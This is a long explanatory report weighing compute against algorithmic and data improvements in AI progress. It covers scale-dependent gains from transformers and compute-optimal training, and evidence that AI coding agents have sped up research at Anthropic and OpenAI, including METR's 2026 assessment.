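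The 64% supports the view that compute dominates, as does the fact that the increase in compute was a thousand times as large as the gain in efficiency. But with the old methods, the final model would have needed ten thousand times as much compute, which supports the view that ideas matter more. If its training run cost $100 million, it would have cost $1 trillion with the old methods, and nobody would have built it. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows what would have happened if research had stopped or if twice as many people had been doing it.

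Hernandez and Brown estimated a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for about 20% of the combined gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while compute grew roughly a million-fold, which puts the share from algorithms at 42%.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contributed. The method adds the contributing factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the model's predictions. By this measure, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a simple recurrent network from 2012 to a more advanced one from 2016, but only about 7% from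 a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer. They think algorithms' share of progress probably fell because companies increased compute even faster, not because ideas were drying up. The share could fall this way even at a lab that doubled its research output, if it also quadrupled its chips.

The answer also depends on which models researchers compare. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the effects of compute, methods the whole field shares, each company's own advantage, and whatever was peculiar to a single model. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress in shared methods contributed a factor of only 7.5. They attribute 80–90% of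 the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to compute.

But the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% on the same test fell 50-fold among the major developers. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to that drop. So better methods did much more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to produce new records.

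Mertens and colleagues relied on outside guesses for the compute behind the largest proprietary models, though their main result holds without them. They also left out reasoning models, which used the labs' most important new method of the period. This may be why they found no further shared gain in models released after the middle of 2024.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly measure progress by benchmark scores instead of how well models predict text, because benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model. They also mostly find faster progress. The last column below shows the share of growth in effective compute that would come from better methods under each estimate if training compute grows fivefold a year, the current rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026).

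| Estimate | Measure of performance | Saving per year | Range | Share from methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 38% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 | 44% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 53% |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 59% |
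| Scher's guess, 2025 | Overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 65% |

Assuming the same growth in compute, algorithms supplied either a bit over a third or nearly two-thirds of recent progress, depending on the estimate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. Their figure includes some improvement from the later stages of training, but they had to rely on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1, to separate out the effect of compute.

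Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Models in a family that share a training recipe differ only in compute, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. Improvements in method then appear as a rise in b. They found that k averaged 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But they had only three usable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Estimated separately, the families gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20.

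The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, Scher took the successive models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average across levels was a factor of 60 a year, but the median was 16, and his overall guess was 20. In the online discussion, he conceded that starting from models that used a lot of compute, such as Grok, was a weakness, but said that three ability levels without such models still showed a fall of 16 to 26 times a year.

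Anson Ho warns that trend lines like these are based on only a handful of data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

There are good reasons for the newer figures to be higher. Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, before the best models began to improve faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, these models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, around the time reasoning models appeared. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress, because developers tune models to do well on them. Dario Amodei's 2025 guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), was about four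 times a year. The evidence supports a saving of several times a year, but hardly a more exact figure.

The cost of running models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimates that better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about 3 each year.

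This matters for automated research because a lab can run more AI researchers on the same chips if each one needs less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined that estimate with three based on training and got an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli then simulated whether progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. It did in 49% of the simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than the other five inputs together. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

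### What the measure misses

Ho and colleagues can't tell whether later models needed less text because their algorithms used it better or because the text was better. Anson Ho now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses that term for better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more at larger scale.

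Distillation, which complicated Hooker's case for small models, can also inflate the measured gains from better algorithms. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirty times, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also mostly leave out training after pre-training, because labs publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to work out a trend. The best evidence is about individual improvements. For example, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on tests of science and mathematics.

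That comparison leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers. If a lab moves compute from training to answering, the change will look like an efficiency gain when only training compute is counted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the extra cost may not last, since the price of reaching a given ability at run time falls quickly.

The measure is worst at valuing wholly new abilities. Hernandez and Brown start counting from AlexNet, so they give it no credit for outperforming every earlier system. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. If they are right, the measure leaves out new ideas when they matter most. But nobody is likely to test the estimate, because that would mean using so much compute on an obsolete method.

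It also leaves out the compute used to find each improvement, since it counts only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a lab could easily use more compute finding an improvement than the improvement saves on the next model.

### Tuning, data work and ideas

Many of the measured gains didn't need a clever idea. Hernandez and Brown found that lowering the learning rate smoothly, instead of in sudden steps, often improved a network's efficiency by two to four times. Shrinking ResNet-50, a popular image network, to a size that suited the target saved another factor of 2.1. The EfficientNet paper credits much of the network's improvement to an automated search through possible designs.

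Other gains came from ideas. Batch normalisation, a form of the rescaling that Aschenbrenner counted among the simple breakthroughs, cut the compute for one image classifier 14-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut compute about 7-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is a fifth of the algorithmic progress they measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a much larger share to the transformer.

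Mertens and colleagues found large differences even within companies. After they adjusted for release date and developer, the models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap must come from specialisation or errors in the compute figures. But a company's staff presumably know much the same techniques from one model to the next, so much of the gap probably comes from how well they prepared the data and tuned each model.

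But the measure leaves out some engineering. It counts arithmetic operations, so it doesn't change when an engineer makes the same operations run twice as fast on the same chip. In the DawnBench contest, the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that better algorithms had cut the number of operations needed for that accuracy only tenfold, over about four years. Much of the remaining saving came from cheaper computing and engineers making fuller use of the hardware.

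Small improvements like those made by Karpathy's agent also count as algorithmic progress, so the labour claim can be true even if the rate of algorithmic progress is high.

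## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. But some methods may have scale-dependent gains, which grow with the amount of compute used. If such methods account for much of the measured progress, some of the progress credited to new ideas came from applying old ideas to larger models. A lab with many automated researchers but no extra chips would then improve more slowly than the estimates suggest.

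### What the small improvements add up to

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), a team at MIT tried to identify which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped older components, one at a time, into a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

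| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network's weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| Marking word positions by rotation | Marking them with fixed waves | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17 times |
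| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gives an expected gain of 3.43 times, but reversing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33 times. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Combining separate ablation results therefore tends to exaggerate progress. The team also noticed that papers proposing an innovation usually reported much larger gains from it than later papers did.

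The full move from the best earlier design to a modern transformer gave about a 6-fold gain at this size. Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models, so the team relied on published results. They estimated a gain of at most 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, and less than 10-fold from everything they hadn't tested. The total gain was less than 100-fold, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

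### Two lines with different slopes

The team then looked for the missing gain at larger scales. They trained a series of transformers and a series of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading language models before the transformer. LSTMs read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

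With C for training compute and 1.9 as the estimated floor, the fitted curves are:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

If you plot the loss above the floor against compute on logarithmic scales, both curves become straight lines, and the transformer's line is steeper. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer, according to these two formulas.

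| Transformer's compute | Loss reached | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 5.37 | 6.2 × 10^15 | 6 times |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 37 times |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 times |
| 10^21 | 2.86 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 times |
| 10^23 | 2.53 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 7,900 times |

The LSTM and transformer exponents differ by only 0.026, but every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 6. The lines cross near 10^13 operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. A transformer built with 2017-era components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so refinements since then have barely changed the exponent.

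The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of how to divide compute between model size and data. The MIT team calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was right and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan and colleagues' advice. At 10^20 operations, near the largest runs that Kaplan and colleagues could study, the developer would use only about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary, compared with about 7 times at 10^23.

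That calculation uses constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 10^23 operations falls to about fourfold, the top of the two-to-fourfold range that Ho and colleagues had calculated. The gain still grows with scale, but the rebalancing was probably a smaller improvement than the MIT team calculated.

### How far the 88% can be trusted

The team reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, about a third of Ho and colleagues' figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for a factor of 2,700, or 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In a separate sensitivity analysis, the team started from a lower total of 3,360-fold, and the two changes accounted for 88% of it. In both versions, all the other innovations combined contributed a factor of about 2.6. At the larger compute budgets of 2025, the total gain rises to 21,400-fold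 and the share from the two changes rises to 91%.

Most of this gain comes from extending the two lines far beyond the data. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so only the top row of the table above lies fully within their range. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude.

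The estimated total gain is also very sensitive to the slopes. When the team held the loss at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so their dominance is more certain than the size of the reconstructed gains.

A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But the team trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and transformers have a greater advantage on long texts. They also cite a 2021 study of speech models that found the same difference in slopes, although other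 comparisons of architectures have found little difference.

The reconstruction leaves out most improvements in data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined the public model recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. At the largest budget, better model recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, while better data made it 12 times as efficient. All the recipes were transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain supports the MIT team's finding that later refinements bring modest gains at small scale. But the larger gain from data suggests that the 88% would be considerably lower if the total included data.

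The data gains may also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. Patel and his co-author suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for junk data. They also think that measuring progress by compute saved undervalues work on models, because much of that work keeps large training runs from failing.

### The choice of reference algorithm

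When gains depend on scale, it is hard to define a single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a lab trains a transformer with 10^21 operations and later uses the same recipe with 10^23. The recipe is 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM at the smaller scale and 7,900 times as efficient at the larger one. Someone using the LSTM as the baseline would report a sixfold improvement even though the algorithm had not changed, while someone using the transformer as the baseline would report none.

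*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so relative to that baseline the growth rate is zero. A steep long-run trend therefore doesn't show that researchers are still improving on their current methods.

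One way around this is to hold compute fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the reconstructed gain of 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155 times at a constant 10^18 operations. The compute needed for a given result halves about every 7 months with the first figure and about every 13 months with the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then looks much slower still.

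Forethought thinks the MIT team may even have understated how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. It cites one estimate that mixture-of-experts models are 7 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^22 operations, and another that they are 20 times as efficient at 10^20. In each study, the advantage grows with compute. The two estimates disagree badly, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 that the team assumed.

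### Why earlier estimates missed the change in slope

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. Some of their formulas gave transformers different exponents from other networks or let the exponents change over time. Their preferred formula, which kept the exponents constant, predicted held-out results only slightly better than these alternatives, which typically explained 88 to 91% of the variation. The data gave little sign of changing exponents but couldn't rule them out.

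Methods and compute budgets improved together, so a single method whose advantage grows with compute looks much like a series of new methods arriving over time. To separate the two explanations, Ho and colleagues would have needed old architectures trained with modern amounts of compute, and hardly anyone pays for such training runs. They did warn against applying their long-run trend to very small models.

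Their separate estimate for the transformer also couldn't reveal a large change in slope, because they assumed that the transformer lowered the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale. The estimated gain was 6.6 times at 10^22 operations and 7.2 times at 10^25, but that stability follows largely from the assumption. When Ho and colleagues combined benchmark scores in 2025, they were again short of data. They had too few models to check whether the rate of progress was the same at 10^21 and 10^25 operations, so they assumed it was.

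Mertens and colleagues found that better methods helped most below the frontier, which seems to be evidence against this, but all the models they studied came after the field had adopted both transformers and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Even so, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same level of ability. Data and specialisation may explain some of this difference, but it is a good reason not to treat everything besides those two big changes as unimportant.

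### Innovations that look bad in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already argued, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), that the biggest advances need scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at different scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until developers use more compute. From published results, they estimated that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times as efficient and mixture-of-experts 7 to 11 times, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent advances were smaller, such as 1.7 times for the rotary method of marking word positions.

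They then tested several methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary positions and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

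Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips some of these comparisons, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing information between comparisons. Both looked harmful in the smaller model and almost neutral in the larger one. A researcher who tested them only at the smaller size would have rejected them.

Two sizes so close together can't show what happens in models thousands of times larger. The supposedly compute-independent methods also lost much of their advantage in the larger model, so the label doesn't fit them very well. Sanderson and colleagues report lower losses for the larger model with either attention method than without it, so by their own definition both figures should be above 1. The experiment is decent evidence that rankings can change with size, but it only weakly indicates how much.

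In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) goes further than the experiments he co-authored, suggesting that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. This estimate relies heavily on figures from the papers that introduced each method, which the MIT team found to be too high.

### How much compute it takes to find an idea

Discovering an idea that helps mostly in large models doesn't necessarily require a large experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that developers used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced those innovations.

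The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chips of the mid-2020s. Barnett concluded that half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

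Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. His totals leave out failed attempts and later checks that an idea still helps in large models, which could easily take more compute than the original experiments. They also exclude closed models and everything after pre-training. Researchers therefore used more compute than he counted, though they might have managed with less if they had been short of it.

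The compute used for innovations that needed substantial training grew about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year, and the computing power a dollar could buy grew 1.3-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which is a large experiment for a university but an ordinary one for a leading lab.

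This growth is slower than that of the largest training runs, whose compute grew roughly fourfold each year. Published experiments have therefore shrunk relative to the largest runs by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This supports Davidson's argument that researchers can learn from experiments using ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. The support would be much weaker if labs were also doing more of the checking at full scale without publishing it.

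The two big changes also differ in how easily a small experiment could have revealed them. The MIT team's fit shows the transformer is already 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations, which an H100 at full speed performs in about one second. A few slightly larger runs would show the advantage growing. But Hoffmann and colleagues' rule makes almost no difference to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 operations, so a researcher working at that scale would have had little reason to prefer it. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, described the opposite problem, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

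### DeepSeek and restricted compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of innovation under a chip shortage, because US export controls limited its access to the best chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which are weaker than H100s. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts, a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, and lower-precision arithmetic in the parts of training where it does little harm.

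The case shows that better methods can make up for a large disadvantage in chips. It also shows how research and engineering work together, since mixture-of-experts is an old idea that is hard to run efficiently across thousands of chips. But the factor of 11 isn't a clean measure of algorithmic progress, because the two companies used different chips and data, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The hours also cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it.

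DeepSeek also used a lot of compute in absolute terms. Its final run took enough to keep 1,000 chips busy for almost four months. Josephson points out that the methods that helped it most were compute-dependent, so they might have been much less useful to a company that could afford only small models. DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

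DeepSeek also drew on other people's research. It had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. A lab with few chips can evidently refine published ideas and add good ones of its own. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence of how quickly the whole field would advance if every lab had few chips.

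### Consequences for automated research

People who think AI research depends on rare ideas can point out that one new architecture, the transformer, accounts for most of the reconstructed gain. Karpathy's agent is good at finding small refinements, similar to the changes that together contributed a factor of 2.6. If automated researchers could find only refinements like these, they might improve today's transformers for years without discovering anything as valuable as the transformer itself.

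Supporters of Sutton can answer that the transformer became so valuable because companies kept giving it more compute. Its advantage in the table rises from 6 times to 7,900 times without another idea, which is close to what the bitter lesson predicts. Turning a small architecture into a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of engineering. The data improvements that the MIT team left out are well suited to automation too. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Dwarkesh cites, noted that automated researchers could test many of them simply by training models on different collections of text.

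People who expect compute to hold back an automated lab can point to scale-dependent gains as a second reason. The lab needs chips for experiments, and it also needs larger training runs to get the full benefit of its discoveries. It could enlarge its final run for a while by taking chips from experiments, but it could do this only once, and it would discover less.

Davidson points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Scale-dependence also weakens this point, because larger training runs could have kept measured progress steady while researchers found fewer new ideas.

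Past progress at fixed compute may still be a poor guide to what automated researchers would find. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new methods worth using, so there may be many undiscovered methods that would work at today's large compute budgets. It also argues that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. With 2026 levels of compute, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that researchers would need little judgement to notice its advantage.

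Anson Ho thinks the need for larger training runs makes a runaway driven by software alone less likely than he used to believe, though better data might avoid that need. In his essay for Epoch AI, he still puts the chance that automated research would raise software efficiency 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

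## Whether automated engineering has sped up progress at the labs

The leading labs have already handed much of their engineering to AI, which tests the labour claim. Progress should have become several times faster if engineering is most of AI research, but should have sped up much less if judgement or compute holds research back. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of the work AI does. Outsiders have examined the effect on the pace of progress in depth only at Anthropic, where the evaluator METR estimates that the pace roughly doubled.

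### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as write it, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad the count.

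Staff report a smaller gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and considered it little evidence about the level of risk.

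Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code finishes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

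eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. It equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, including time from agents running in parallel and agents that other agents started. An afternoon an agent spends on a useless fix therefore adds as much to the total as an afternoon spent on a good one.

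OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of research tasks. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

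The agents also needed help with engineering. Their success rates were rising, but over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest. As AI takes over some tasks, the ones it can't do take up more of researchers' time, and limited compute may hold progress back more. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more compute. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

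### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get to a lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

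The main public measure of progress at the labs is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

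METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, then on a simple reading, attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

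Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most direct evidence on whether automated engineering helps researchers find better methods. Even the full data might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

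The result was still higher than many well-informed people had expected. In February, Amodei had put the overall gain from coding models at 15 to 20%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.)

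### Whether AI caused the acceleration

After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the pace at the frontier roughly doubled, and almost all of the acceleration came from OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

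This explanation fits the public data fairly well. If coding agents had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, but it isn't moving that fast. The explanation would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since the comparison period would already include OpenAI's earlier acceleration.

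METR judges that AI explains why Anthropic's progress has stayed fast, even if something else started the acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out this distinction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but METR's reasons are redacted. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A single change of method can also keep progress faster for a long time. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace remained roughly constant after 2024.

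Part of the apparent acceleration could also be a one-off jump. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which had been Anthropic's largest. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. The lasting acceleration would then be about two-thirds as large as METR's main estimate suggests.

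Mowshowitz accepts that a jump alone could explain the public models, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and are probably different versions of them, so they add less evidence than separate models would.

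Anthropic's spending on research compute may matter even more. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer the objection if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than its compute for training.

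Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research labour and research compute are about equally important:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives about 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion. But the split depends partly on how causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI was still one of the causes. The distinction between labour and compute matters a great deal to a regulator, because if progress also depends on compute, limiting research compute would slow it even if AI kept getting better at engineering.

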